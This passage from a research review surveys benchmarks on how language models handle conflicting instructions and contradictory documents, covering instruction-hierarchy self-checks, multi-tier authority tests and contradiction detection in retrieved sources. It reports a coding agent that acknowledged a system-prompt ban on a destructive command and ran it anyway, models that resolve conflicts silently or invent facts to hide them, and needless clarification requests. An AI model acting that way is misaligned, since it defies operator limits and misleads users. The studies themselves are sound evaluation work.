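A larger test with compatible instructions rules out that explanation for Gemma. The test was part of an evaluation of two self-checks, each of which has a model look for conflicts in its own conversation. These checks run while the model is answering, unlike tools that examine a system prompt before anyone uses it.

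The input check runs while the model writes its main answer. If it detects a conflict, the system discards the unfinished answer, adds a warning about which kind of instruction to follow, and starts again. The draft check runs once the draft is complete. It tests whether the user's request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction and whether the draft violates one. If the draft does violate one, the model rewrites it.

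| Model | Input check: conflicts caught | Input check: false alarms | Draft check: conflicts caught | Draft check: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |

These figures are for the rule-following conversations, and the false alarm rates leave out warnings that a judge considered reasonable. With the input check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly as many conflicts as the other models but raised far more false alarms. When the system prompt protected a secret, its input check caught 79.3% of conflicts, compared with 93.0% for GPT-5.3 and 96.1% for Gemma.

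The draft check reduced rule violations by 81–99%, depending on the model. The input check helped somewhat less. Even a fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, reduced violations sharply, so the models could have avoided many of the original failures with a little prompting.

The checks did little harm when there was no conflict. With eight exchanges inserted, Gemma met the rule-following requirements 96.1% of the time without either check, 96.3% with the input check and 97.2% with the draft check. The input check increased the median response time by 17% and the draft check by 48%.

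Neither check is designed to inform the user. The prompt for rewriting a draft includes an instruction to leave out explanations, so a user may never learn that the system prompt overrode their request.

### Up to twelve levels of authority

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, may receive instructions from more sources than the usual hierarchy covers. For example, a coding agent may read several instruction files that the developer trusts to different degrees. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created ManyIH-Bench to test up to 12 levels of authority. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that when instructions conflict, it should follow the one with the lower number. About half of the 853 tasks are short programming problems with 12 style rules each, such as competing rules to indent with two spaces,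 four spaces or a tab. The rest adapt instructions written for 46 real-world agents.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. A programming task counts as passed only if the code works and follows all of the roughly six winning style rules. A model that followed each of six rules 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 43% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score of at least 80% is possible despite some faulty items.

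Models were less accurate on programming tasks with 12 levels of authority and up to 11 conflicts than on tasks with six levels and no conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the number of rules to follow stayed the same. The harder tasks also had more instructions in total, so it is unclear whether the added levels, conflicts or instructions caused the fall.

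Low scores on ManyIH-Bench are weak evidence of poor detection, partly because the prompt already warns that instructions may conflict. When Zhang and colleagues switched off reasoning in two Claude models, the models worked through each conflict in the visible answer before writing the code, which suggests they could recognise many of the conflicts.

Models also reacted to details that should not matter. In a version of the test where the instruction with the higher number took priority, changing the numbers slightly without changing their order reversed the result on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's programming tasks, though variation between runs may explain part of this.

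### Position, role and label

Sources differ in more than authority. A system prompt, for example, usually comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and may carry a label such as "Operator policy". In an October 2026 study, Laddha and colleagues varied these features separately while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. They ran 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios and used programs to score nearly 1.9 million replies. Unless noted otherwise, their percentages cover only replies that clearly followed one of the competing instructions.

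When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72–95% of the time. When the same two instructions were in separate messages, this fell to 23–63%.

Most models usually did not follow an operator's instruction in the system prompt when a later instruction conflicted with it. Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction in 6–17% of conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, did so in 63% and 76%. A benchmark that always puts the user's conflicting request last may therefore penalise a model for favouring recent messages, even if the model detects every conflict.

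In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was in the real system prompt than when it was labelled text in a user message. But the chat formats also place descriptions of the available tools in the system prompt, so the system role itself may not be the cause.

A claim of authority in the text can influence a model more than the message's official role, such as system or user. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in models from 2024. Among responses that met exactly one of two conflicting requirements, GPT-4o-mini followed the system prompt over the user 47.5% of the time. When both requirements were in a single user message, it followed the one described as having the support of most experts over the one described as a minority suggestion 77.8% of the time.

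### Conflicts in coding agents

The content of a rule also affects whether models obey it. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents on 32 cases, each with one conflict between two of three sources: the system prompt, the user and the project's instruction file. It did not rank the sources and recorded only which one each model followed. Models usually followed the system prompt or the user over the project file. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models followed the system prompt between 36.0% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) and 60.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time.

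These averages combine rules that models followed at very different rates. In one scenario, the system prompt banned a command that can permanently discard work, and the user asked for it. Six of the eight models never ran the command, while ChatGLM-4.6 always did. In another, the system prompt limited replies to 300 words, and the user wanted as much detail as possible. No model kept to the limit more than 67% of the time, and two always exceeded it. There were too few cases for the exact rates to mean much, but a word limit is about as easy to notice as a banned command, so the models probably gave the two rules different weight.

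One transcript shows this directly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 acknowledged the ban, ran the command anyway, and recommended a second command that deletes files.

### How often models mention the conflict

Geng and colleagues also measured how often models acknowledged a conflict without being asked. They used 1,200 prompts in which the system prompt and the user set incompatible requirements for things like language, length or capital letters. They counted a response as an acknowledgement if it contained a statement that the instructions conflicted, a request for clarification or an explanation of which requirement the model had chosen. The last three columns of the table cover only the responses that acknowledged the conflict.

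| Model (2024) | Acknowledged the conflict | Then followed system prompt | Then followed user | Then followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 20.3% | 30.7% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama-8B | 15.9% | 20.4% | 50.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 47.9% | 0.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 50.0% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

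Some of these percentages are based on very few responses. Claude's come from 32 acknowledgements, GPT-4o-mini's from 26 and Qwen's from one. The contrast between GPT-4o and Llama-70B is more reliable. GPT-4o followed the user in only one of about 144 acknowledged conflicts, while Llama-70B followed the user more often than the system prompt. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Following neither requirement is not always a bad outcome, since that column includes answers in both languages and probably some replies that only asked which requirement to follow.

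The open-weight models that Laddha and colleagues tested flagged conflicts even less often. When they followed one of two conflicting instructions, they flagged the conflict or hedged in 0.14–2.92% of replies. The gpt-oss models did so most often. These figures come from a keyword search, which may have missed unusual wording.

They also leave out replies in which the model took no action, which made up 18–23% of usable replies from the gpt-oss models. Many of those replies asked the user a question, but not necessarily about the conflict. In a published example, gpt-oss-120b asks for the data it is supposed to process and does not mention that its instructions conflict.

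A model could mention the conflict and still follow the lower-ranked source. Given five incompatible instructions about which tool to call, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five and their sources. It then followed the user over the operator, on the grounds that the user's instruction was the "most immediate and explicit".

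## Documents that contradict each other

When two retrieved web pages give different dates for the same event, a model has no ranking to follow like the one developers can set between a system prompt and a user. It has to notice the disagreement from the pages' content, then work out whether one page is out of date, one is wrong, or the question has no settled answer. Most tests use contradictions that researchers planted, because the labels are then known in advance. Others use contradictions that already existed in Wikipedia, search results or scientific abstracts. Scores on one kind of test are poor predictors of scores on the other.

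### Planted contradictions in sets of documents

Gokul and colleagues, whose three detection tasks are described above, built 1,867 sets of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Of these, 700 sets contain no contradiction. In 491 sets, one document contradicts itself. To create these, Claude 3 Sonnet picked a sentence from a document, reversed its meaning and wrote a paragraph that continued from the reversed sentence. The researchers then inserted that paragraph into the original document. In another 356 sets, they made the new paragraph a separate document, so two documents contradict each other.

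The other 320 sets contain conditional contradictions, in which a third document makes two others incompatible. Gokul and colleagues define these using one statement from each document. Statement p is compatible with q and with r, but

r ⟹ (p ⊕ q)

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two statements is true. In the holiday example from earlier, p is that the family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, q is that it goes skiing every winter, and r is that it takes one holiday a year, always in winter. Any two of these can be true together. With p and q, the family could take two trips. With p and r it takes one trip to the tropics, and with q and r it takes one trip to the mountains. All three together would require a single trip to be both. The formula is slightly too strong, because r still allows p and q to both be false. The prompt for writing these documents asked only that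 p and q could not both be true.

The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the yes-or-no question of whether the documents conflict. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | False alarms, of clean sets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Plain | 90.1% | 29.6% | 5.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 95.1% | 56.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% |
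| Claude 3 Haiku | Plain | 91.3% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Step by step | 94.8% | 34.4% | 3.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 91.6% | 53.5% | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 98.7% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 81.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 69.9% | 30.1% | 21.6% | 42.1% |

Precision was above 90% in six of the eight settings, but recall never exceeded 57%. As a result, none of the models reached the 76.9% F1 of a detector that always answers "yes".

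Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to catch. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 89% of them but only 33% of the contradictions within a single document. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one document for consistency. The wording of the question may also have contributed to this gap, because a model could easily take "Do the documents contain conflicting information?" to mean disagreements between documents.

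Other details had less consistent effects. Most models caught more contradictions when the reversed sentence was central to the document. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 61.8% for contradicting passages of at most 50 words to 53.4% for those of 151–200 words. Placing the two conflicting documents far apart did not make detection worse, and with the plain prompt Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 percentage points better than with them close together.

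### What step-by-step prompting changed

The two prompts differ only in the instruction to think step by step. Adding it changed every model's recall by 27–34 points, raising it in three models and lowering it in Llama 3.3 70B.

Only the two Claude models clearly got better at telling contradictory sets from clean ones. Claude 3 Sonnet's recall nearly doubled while its false alarm rate stayed at about 5%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 30% of contradictory sets, up from 1%, but it also flagged 22% of clean sets, up from almost none, so most of its apparent improvement came from answering "yes" more often. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" less often, which removed nearly all of its false alarms but also most of its correct detections. It caught 49% of contradictions between two documents, down from 89%, and fewer than 3% of those within one document.

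It is unclear why the same instruction had opposite effects. Writing out the reasoning may lead some models to find a reading that reconciles the documents, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Recall on this test therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Llama 3.3 70B has far higher recall than Claude 3 Sonnet with the plain prompt, but far lower recall with the other prompt.

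### Doubtful labels

On conditional contradictions, the best models did about as well as the annotators, who recognised only 17 of 40 (42.5%). Claude 3 Sonnet caught about 44% with the step-by-step prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B caught about 45% with the plain prompt. These two figures are estimates calculated from each model's overall recall and its recall on the other two types.

Gokul and colleagues take the annotators' misses as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. They rechecked the 16 simpler cases that the annotators had missed and judged all of them contradictory, but they report no such check for the 23 conditional cases the annotators missed. If those 23 contain no contradiction and the sample is typical, about 184 of the 320 conditional labels are wrong, and a perfect detector would score a recall of only 84%.

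The published examples suggest that some labels are wrong. In one conditional case, the first two documents are identical and describe a man called David C as a passionate abstract painter. The third describes him as devoting all his time to a single pursuit, which could be painting, so the documents don't conflict. Even the holiday example depends on an unstated assumption, because a family that lives near a ski slope can ski every winter without going on holiday.

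A planted document can also contain more contradictions than its label indicates. In one case labelled as a disagreement between two documents, the altered document says that Apple Remote Desktop is not a Macintosh application made by Apple, then describes it as software developed by Apple. A model could reasonably call this a self-contradiction, but the test would mark that answer wrong. This may partly explain why even the best model named the right type only about 40% of the time.

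### The same caution with pairs of passages

A year earlier, Cheng and colleagues found the same combination of high precision and low recall in a simpler test, with only two passages at a time. They took questions with known answers and had Llama 3 70B invent alternative answers and write a passage supporting each one. A pair of passages counted as conflicting if they supported different answers and as clean if they supported the same one. Three annotators checked 200 pairs, and their majority verdict agreed with 92% of the labels. Most of the faulty labels came from ambiguous questions, such as who was president of the United States, where the answer depends on the period.

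In passages about a paragraph long, GPT-4 found 71.4% of the conflicts (recall), and 93.9% of the conflicts it reported were real (precision). Claude 3 Sonnet had a recall of 74.6% and a precision of 98.3%. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B, found only 24.3% and 22.5% of the conflicts, though both had a precision above 95%.

A classifier trained for natural language inference beat every language model in this test. Its F1 was 90.9% on the longer passages, compared with 84.7% for the two best language models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For that score, Cheng and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting whenever the classifier rated contradiction as more likely than entailment, even if it rated "neither" as most likely. Under the usual rule, which requires contradiction to be the most likely of the three, its F1 was 76.5%. A detector's caution can therefore depend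 largely on where its threshold is set. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" has no threshold that a user can adjust directly, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect.

Claude 3 Sonnet caught about three-quarters of the conflicts in this test, but only 57% of the two-document contradictions in Gokul and colleagues' test with the plain prompt. The tests differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that a model given just two passages on the same question doesn't have to find which texts to compare.

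Cheng and colleagues also varied how many of the four facts in each passage conflicted with the other passage, from one to three. GPT-4 caught 70.6% of pairs with one conflicting fact and 98.0% of those with two. Claude 3 Haiku caught 38.6% and 70.6%. Having two chances to find a conflict explains most of the rise, as it did for requests with several contradictory requirements. Adding facts on which the passages agreed made little difference for most models.

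Models caught more conflicts when the two passages had similar wording, because a difference stands out when nearly every other word matches. In one example, a passage names Samantha Fox as the winner of Britain's Next Top Model 2016, and an altered copy names Chloe Keenan in an otherwise identical sentence. GPT-4 caught 79.6% of conflicts between a passage and its altered copy, compared with 68.5% of conflicts between passages written separately. Claude 3 Haiku's rates were 61.5% and 50.0%.

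Cheng and colleagues also had the two Claude 3 models answer 120 questions from conflicting passages. Sonnet picked one answer without giving a reasonable explanation 24% of the time, and Haiku 38%. Both did this more often when they had favoured one of the answers before seeing any passage.

### Disagreement in real search results

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that Google Search returns conflicting results for up to a quarter of unambiguous questions.

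These conflicts arise for different reasons, and the reason affects what a good answer looks like. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions that were likely to produce disagreement and paired each with about nine web pages found through Google. Two annotators with training in linguistics sorted each set of pages into one of five categories, settled their differences through discussion, and passed the result to a third expert for review:

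- **No conflict (161 questions).** The pages give equivalent answers, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" for the date the Titanic set sail.
- **Complementary information (115).** The answers differ but can all be true. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city.
- **Conflicting opinions or research (115).** The pages take incompatible positions, for example on whether fasting helps people with diabetes.
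- **Outdated information (62).** Pages written at different times put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38.
- **Misinformation (5).** One page dates the release of the fifth season of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017, which was actually the day the season ended.

Cattan and colleagues count the last four categories, 297 questions in total, as conflicts. But complementary answers can all be true, so only 182 questions involve a conflict under the stricter definition used for the other tests. The mix depends on which questions were chosen, so it is weak evidence of how often each kind of conflict occurs online. Misinformation is rare among these questions partly because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

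The models had to choose a category for each question, using definitions and examples of each category. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65.3% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60.5%, GPT-4o 59.2%, Gemma 3 27B 53.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%.

The categories overlap at the edges, but people can apply them much more reliably than these models did. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the same five categories for a new benchmark of 736 questions. Its reviewers agreed on the category 94.8% of the time when screening the benchmark and 83.5% when reviewing the training examples.

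### How well the answers suited the conflict

Naming the category is useful only if it leads to a better answer, so Cattan and colleagues also had models answer the questions and used another model to judge whether each answer suited the category. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. With a plain prompt, 59.4–68.3% of answers were suitable, depending on the model. But on questions with one correct answer, 87–92% of answers included it, and the pages supported at least 90% of the factual sentences.

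When the prompt included the correct category of disagreement, the share of suitable answers rose by an average of 24 percentage points, to between 87.6% and 90.6%. The models could evidently write a suitable answer when given the category, though some of the gain may have come from the wording of the labels, since a label such as "conflicting opinions" also gives a clue about how to answer. When the models predicted the category themselves before answering, the share rose by an average of 9 points.

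The table gives the results by category for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, which had the highest score with the plain prompt.

| Category | A suitable answer | Plain prompt | Model predicts category first | Correct category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answers directly, without hedging | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | Combines the partial answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
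| Conflicting opinions or research | Presents the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | Gives the current, correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Nearly all the benefit of predicting the category came from questions with conflicting opinions, where the share of suitable answers doubled. With the plain prompt, the model often gave only one side or strongly favoured one side. On questions without a conflict, predicting the category slightly lowered the share of suitable answers, and the model typically erred by hedging or offering several possible answers. This resembles the trade-off between missed conflicts and false alarms in yes-or-no tests.

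Knowing the category helped least with outdated or false information, probably because a model that knows one page is out of date still has to find out which one.

### Conflicts from fact-checking data

Fact-checking datasets are another source of real contradictions. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) started from claims about climate and health for which earlier researchers had found both supporting and refuting evidence. Annotators turned these claims into 269 questions with conflicting answers and wrote another 408 questions without conflicts. The questions came with an average of 5.6 passages, each about 250 words long. A reviewer who checked 40 questions agreed with 92% of the conflict labels.

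This test measured how many conflicts models conveyed in ordinary answers, rather than in yes-or-no judgments. When the prompt only asked them to answer from the passages, eight models conveyed between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (OpenAI's o3) of the conflicts. When it also told them to point out conflicts, every model's share rose, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points.

The extra instruction helped least when only some of the answers to a question conflicted. It raised average recall from 46.0% to 53.3% on those questions, compared with 54.5% to 71.3% on yes-or-no questions. Finding one disagreement is evidently easier than working out which of several answers disagree. Most tests with planted conflicts don't include such a mixture of answers, though real search results probably often do.

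Nachshoni and colleagues read 160 answers from four models and found errors in 80 of them. The most common error, in 42% of cases, was to give just one of the conflicting answers. In 17% the model merged the answers into something vaguer, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it invented information that made the conflict disappear.

Precision in this test was at least 80% with the plain prompt, but that figure includes only questions with real conflicts. For questions without conflicts, the published results report answer quality but no false alarm rate. False alarms may well be frequent. While building the dataset, Nachshoni and colleagues noticed that even the best models often reported nonexistent conflicts, which is one reason they relied on human annotators.

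### Higher scores from newer models

By 2026, small proprietary models scored far higher on detection. *ConflictScore* includes a benchmark of 2,293 items from five existing datasets, 1,280 with a conflict and 1,013 without. Each item pairs a claim, such as "infinite scrolling is a good web design technique", with a few documents. An item counts as a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it.

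| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms, all clean items | False alarms, controversial questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.0% | 90.1% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.8% | 90.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 5.0% | 29.1% |

The recall of 90% can't be compared directly with the 57% in Gokul and colleagues' test, because the tasks are very different. In the test with 90% recall, the model checks a given claim against one document at a time and labels that document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A simple rule then combines the labels. Because the model is given the claim, it never has to search a whole set of documents for two statements that clash. Giving the model all the documents at once is quicker, but *ConflictScore* reports that this often lowers accuracy, because models merge or overlook contradictory details.

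Most of the clean items are also easy. In four of the five datasets, a clean item consists of one document that supports the claim and two random documents from other questions. A page about a different subject is unlikely to look like a contradiction. The false alarms are concentrated in the fifth dataset, which pairs controversial questions with real web pages on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no false alarms on two of the other datasets but flagged 23 of the 79 clean items (29.1%) in this one. The sample is small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is still a better guide to how the method would perform on search results than the overall rate of 5.0%.

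Bad labels probably lower the recall and precision in the table as well. In a manual check of 50 of Gemini's errors, 28 came from incorrect or outdated labels. In another 11, a document contained statements on both sides. For example, one article suggested that cats can read human emotions and then concluded that no evidence supports this. Only six were plain reasoning mistakes, and the other five came from confusing people or things with similar names.

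*ConflictScore* also measures how well a text reflects disagreement among its sources. It splits the text into claims and counts those that some documents support and others contradict. A second measure calculates, for each claim, the share of contradicting documents among all those that support or contradict it, then averages the shares across claims. If nine documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the share is 0.1. Lower scores are better, because a claim that mentions the disagreement should be consistent with the documents on both sides.

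GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote 100 short reports from conflicting web pages. Between 51% and 54% of their claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts barely reduced this share. GPT-5.4-mini's share fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with more detailed instructions, while the detailed instructions slightly increased Qwen3-32B's share.

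These scores probably understate how balanced the reports were. If a sentence attributes opposite views to two sources, the method may split it into two claims and count both as one-sided. The small effect of the instructions is therefore only weak evidence that models ignored them.

Telling a model about conflicts in its sources can also help it correct its answers. In another experiment, four models answered multiple-choice questions from *TruthfulQA*, a test built around common misconceptions, and then answered again after receiving a list of the conflicts in their sources. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Among questions with a detected conflict, the best of the four, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. In one such error, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal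 in Singapore. The list of conflicts did not help it identify the reliable pages, and it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages claimed that chewing gum is illegal too.

### Why planted and natural contradictions give different results

To separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model, researchers need to run the same models on both planted and natural contradictions. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) did this with five models. The planted contradictions came from Cheng and colleagues' test, and the natural ones came from *WikiContradict* (2024), a set of 253 cases based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. On average, the models identified 74.7% of the planted contradictions and 69.9% of the natural ones.

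Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for almost all of that gap. It identified 83.3% of the planted conflicts and 61.2% of the natural ones. The other four models averaged 72.6% on planted conflicts and 72.1% on natural ones.

Whether detecting a contradiction requires inference seems to matter more than whether the contradiction is natural. Lee and colleagues also planted 1,080 contradictions, many of which require several steps of reasoning. In one, the first passage places the municipality of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. According to the second, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. To see the conflict, a reader has to combine the second passage's two facts and assume that a municipality belongs to only one state. The models identified 64.5% of the planted contradictions, a smaller share than of the natural ones from Wikipedia. They correctly located every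 conflicting point in 40.5% of the planted cases, compared with 55.7% of the natural ones.

All the pairs in this comparison contain a conflict, so it gives no false alarm rates, which makes the ranking of the models hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini did better than o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, on all three sets. But GPT-4o-mini also raised many false alarms on requests with contradictory requirements, so some of its lead here may come from a tendency to report conflicts whether or not they exist.

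*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also suggests that contradictions are harder to detect when they require inference. Its detector caught 78.7% of contradictions planted in PDF documents and 67.4% of those in *WikiContradict*. It caught 75.2% of the explicit Wikipedia contradictions, close to the rate for planted ones, but only 53.6% of those that required reasoning. Naturally occurring contradictions tend to require reasoning more often than planted ones. Someone planting a contradiction usually changes a name, a date or a "did" to "did not", while two people writing independently may disagree without using the same terms.

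Natural sources also contain many apparent contradictions that further reading resolves. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first" came and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of the first car. A model that sees only the snippets could reasonably report a conflict. Planted tests seldom include such cases among their conflict-free items, which tend to be altered copies, paraphrases or unrelated documents. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the detector wrongly flagged 11.3% of pairs in which one text supported the other, but 30.7% of pairs in which the evidence did not settle the claim. A detector with a low false alarm rate on a planted test may therefore still wrongly flag many pages that cover the same topic from different angles.

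Planting contradictions in documents can leave traces that make a test easier or make its labels wrong. One altered passage in the *ConflictScore* benchmark places Brownsea Island "in Christine Ohuruogu", because an automatic substitution replaced the name of a harbour with that of a British runner. The passage is labelled as contradicting the claim that the island is in Poole Harbour. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified it as supporting the claim, presumably because the same sentence places the island opposite the town of Poole.

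Real documents can also contain contradictions that nobody planted. *CLASH* (2026) inserts contradictory clauses into real policy documents and counts a detection as correct only if it matches an inserted pair. Reporting a contradiction that was already in the policies would therefore lower a model's precision.

Natural contradictions avoid these problems, but their labels depend more on interpretation. One question from Nachshoni and colleagues is how much the sea level will rise in the coming decades. The annotators marked a rise of "several meters in 50, 100 or 200 years" as conflicting with a rise of 59 centimetres this century. Both could be true if the several metres took 200 years. A model might therefore explain the difference in time spans and report no conflict, which the test would count as a miss.

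## Noticing a conflict without telling the user

People usually give a model a task without asking whether their instructions or documents conflict. Several studies have compared the conflicts models report when asked with those they mention during ordinary work, and most found a large gap. Its size depends on the model, how obvious the conflict is, and whether the model is writing an answer or taking an action.

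### What models do with contradictory requests

After their yes-or-no test, He and colleagues gave six models *ConInstruct* requests containing one to six conflicts and asked nothing about them. They sorted the 3,600 responses into four behaviours:

- The model does the task without mentioning a conflict.
- The model points out the conflict and asks the user to clarify before it does anything.
- The model points out the conflict, settles it by itself and does the task.
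- The model does something else, such as refusing for an unrelated reason.

GPT-4o caught about 85% of conflicts on the yes-or-no test, but when a request had one or two conflicts, it did the task without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught nearly 99% on the test and alerted users most often, in 45% of cases, either by asking for clarification (36%) or by settling the conflict openly (9%). DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest F1 score on the test, also did most tasks without comment.

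Claude models mentioned conflicts more often as the number of conflicts grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 18% of responses to requests with one conflict and 64% of responses to requests with five or six. It detected 86% of single conflicts when asked directly, so better detection probably explains only part of this rise. The model may also treat a single conflict as something it can resolve without telling the user.

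GPT-4o labelled the responses, including its own, and matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400. In a sample of 100 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4o counted 96 that didn't mention a conflict, while a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted 86. The human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on all 100, so 96 is probably right.

A user who doesn't know about the conflict has little chance of guessing which requirement the model dropped, because studies differ on whether models favor the earlier or the later one. In a study by He and colleagues, models followed an added requirement more often when it came after the one it contradicted than when it came before. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in one message, models mostly followed the first.

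### Telling models to check first

Models stopped hiding most of the conflicts they noticed when they received the prompt described earlier, which instructed them to ask for clarification instead of starting the task if they found a conflict. The table compares responses with and without that prompt.

| Model (2024) | Mentioned the conflict, no checking prompt | Asked for clarification, checking prompt | Asked needlessly on clean requests, checking prompt |
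|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

GPT-4o's jump from 2% to 96% shows that it could already find the conflicts when it wasn't mentioning them. But the prompt also caused all the needless questions in the table, since none of the four models asked any without it. A model that often questions requests containing no conflict will also question some contradictory ones for reasons other than the conflict, so the 96% may slightly overstate how many conflicts GPT-4o understood.

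The prompt also meant that each false alarm left the user without an answer, because the model could only finish the task or ask a question. He and colleagues did not test a prompt that told the model to do the task and add a note about the conflict. With that prompt, a false alarm would only add an unnecessary sentence to the answer.

### Opposing roles in one prompt

Opposing roles are harder to judge than two limits on sentence count, which plainly contradict each other. *Silent Arbitration*, published in November 2026, covers eight pairs of roles and five small or mid-sized models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The system prompt gave a model both roles in a pair, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider, with equal standing and no rule for choosing between them.

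Each pair came with 20 ordinary tasks, 10 leaning towards each role. One was a question about whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models directly whether their two roles were compatible.

| Test | Called the roles incompatible | Mentioned only a tension | Mentioned neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Ordinary task | 7% | 43% | 50% |

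The 96% of direct answers that raised a conflict therefore include many that stopped well short of calling the roles incompatible. The 63% even include answers that mentioned a tension but dismissed it, for example by explaining that the roles only seem contradictory. Asking whether roles are compatible also encourages a model to look for tension. All eight pairs were opposites, so the test doesn't measure how often models wrongly report a conflict between roles that fit together easily.

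Some of the pairs of roles can arguably be combined. A good editor, for example, is both a supportive ally who builds on what is right in a person's thinking and its opposite, a critic who presses on the weakest point. The maximally helpful assistant and the safety-first assistant may not conflict on their tasks, because these come from a collection of requests that are safe to answer, which leaves the cautious role little to withhold. Buyer and seller are harder to reconcile, since one wants the lowest price and the other the highest.

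The models' answers fit this view. Each pair of roles produced up to 1,800 task responses. By the published counts, about half of the responses for a quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer blended the two roles, compared with fewer than one in ten for buyer and seller. Across all pairs, 35% of blended answers still leaned towards one role. Among the few buyer-seller blends, 62% leaned towards the buyer.

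Overall, 45% of task responses took one role's side, 30% blended the roles and 23% presented them separately. Only 2% declined to answer or asked which role to follow. Listing the roles one after the other in the system prompt made separate answers more common, while merging their traits without naming the roles made one-sided answers more common.

The prompt may partly explain why models often didn't mention the conflict. Every version of it instructed the model to answer as a single person, and a remark about conflicting instructions would break that character. The person asking about the horse races also may not have written the system prompt, and so may have no use for a comment about it. The 50% is good evidence that models often leave such conflicts unmentioned, but weaker evidence that they should have mentioned all of them. The gap between the two tests was largest for Llama 3.1 8B,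 while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict during a task.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

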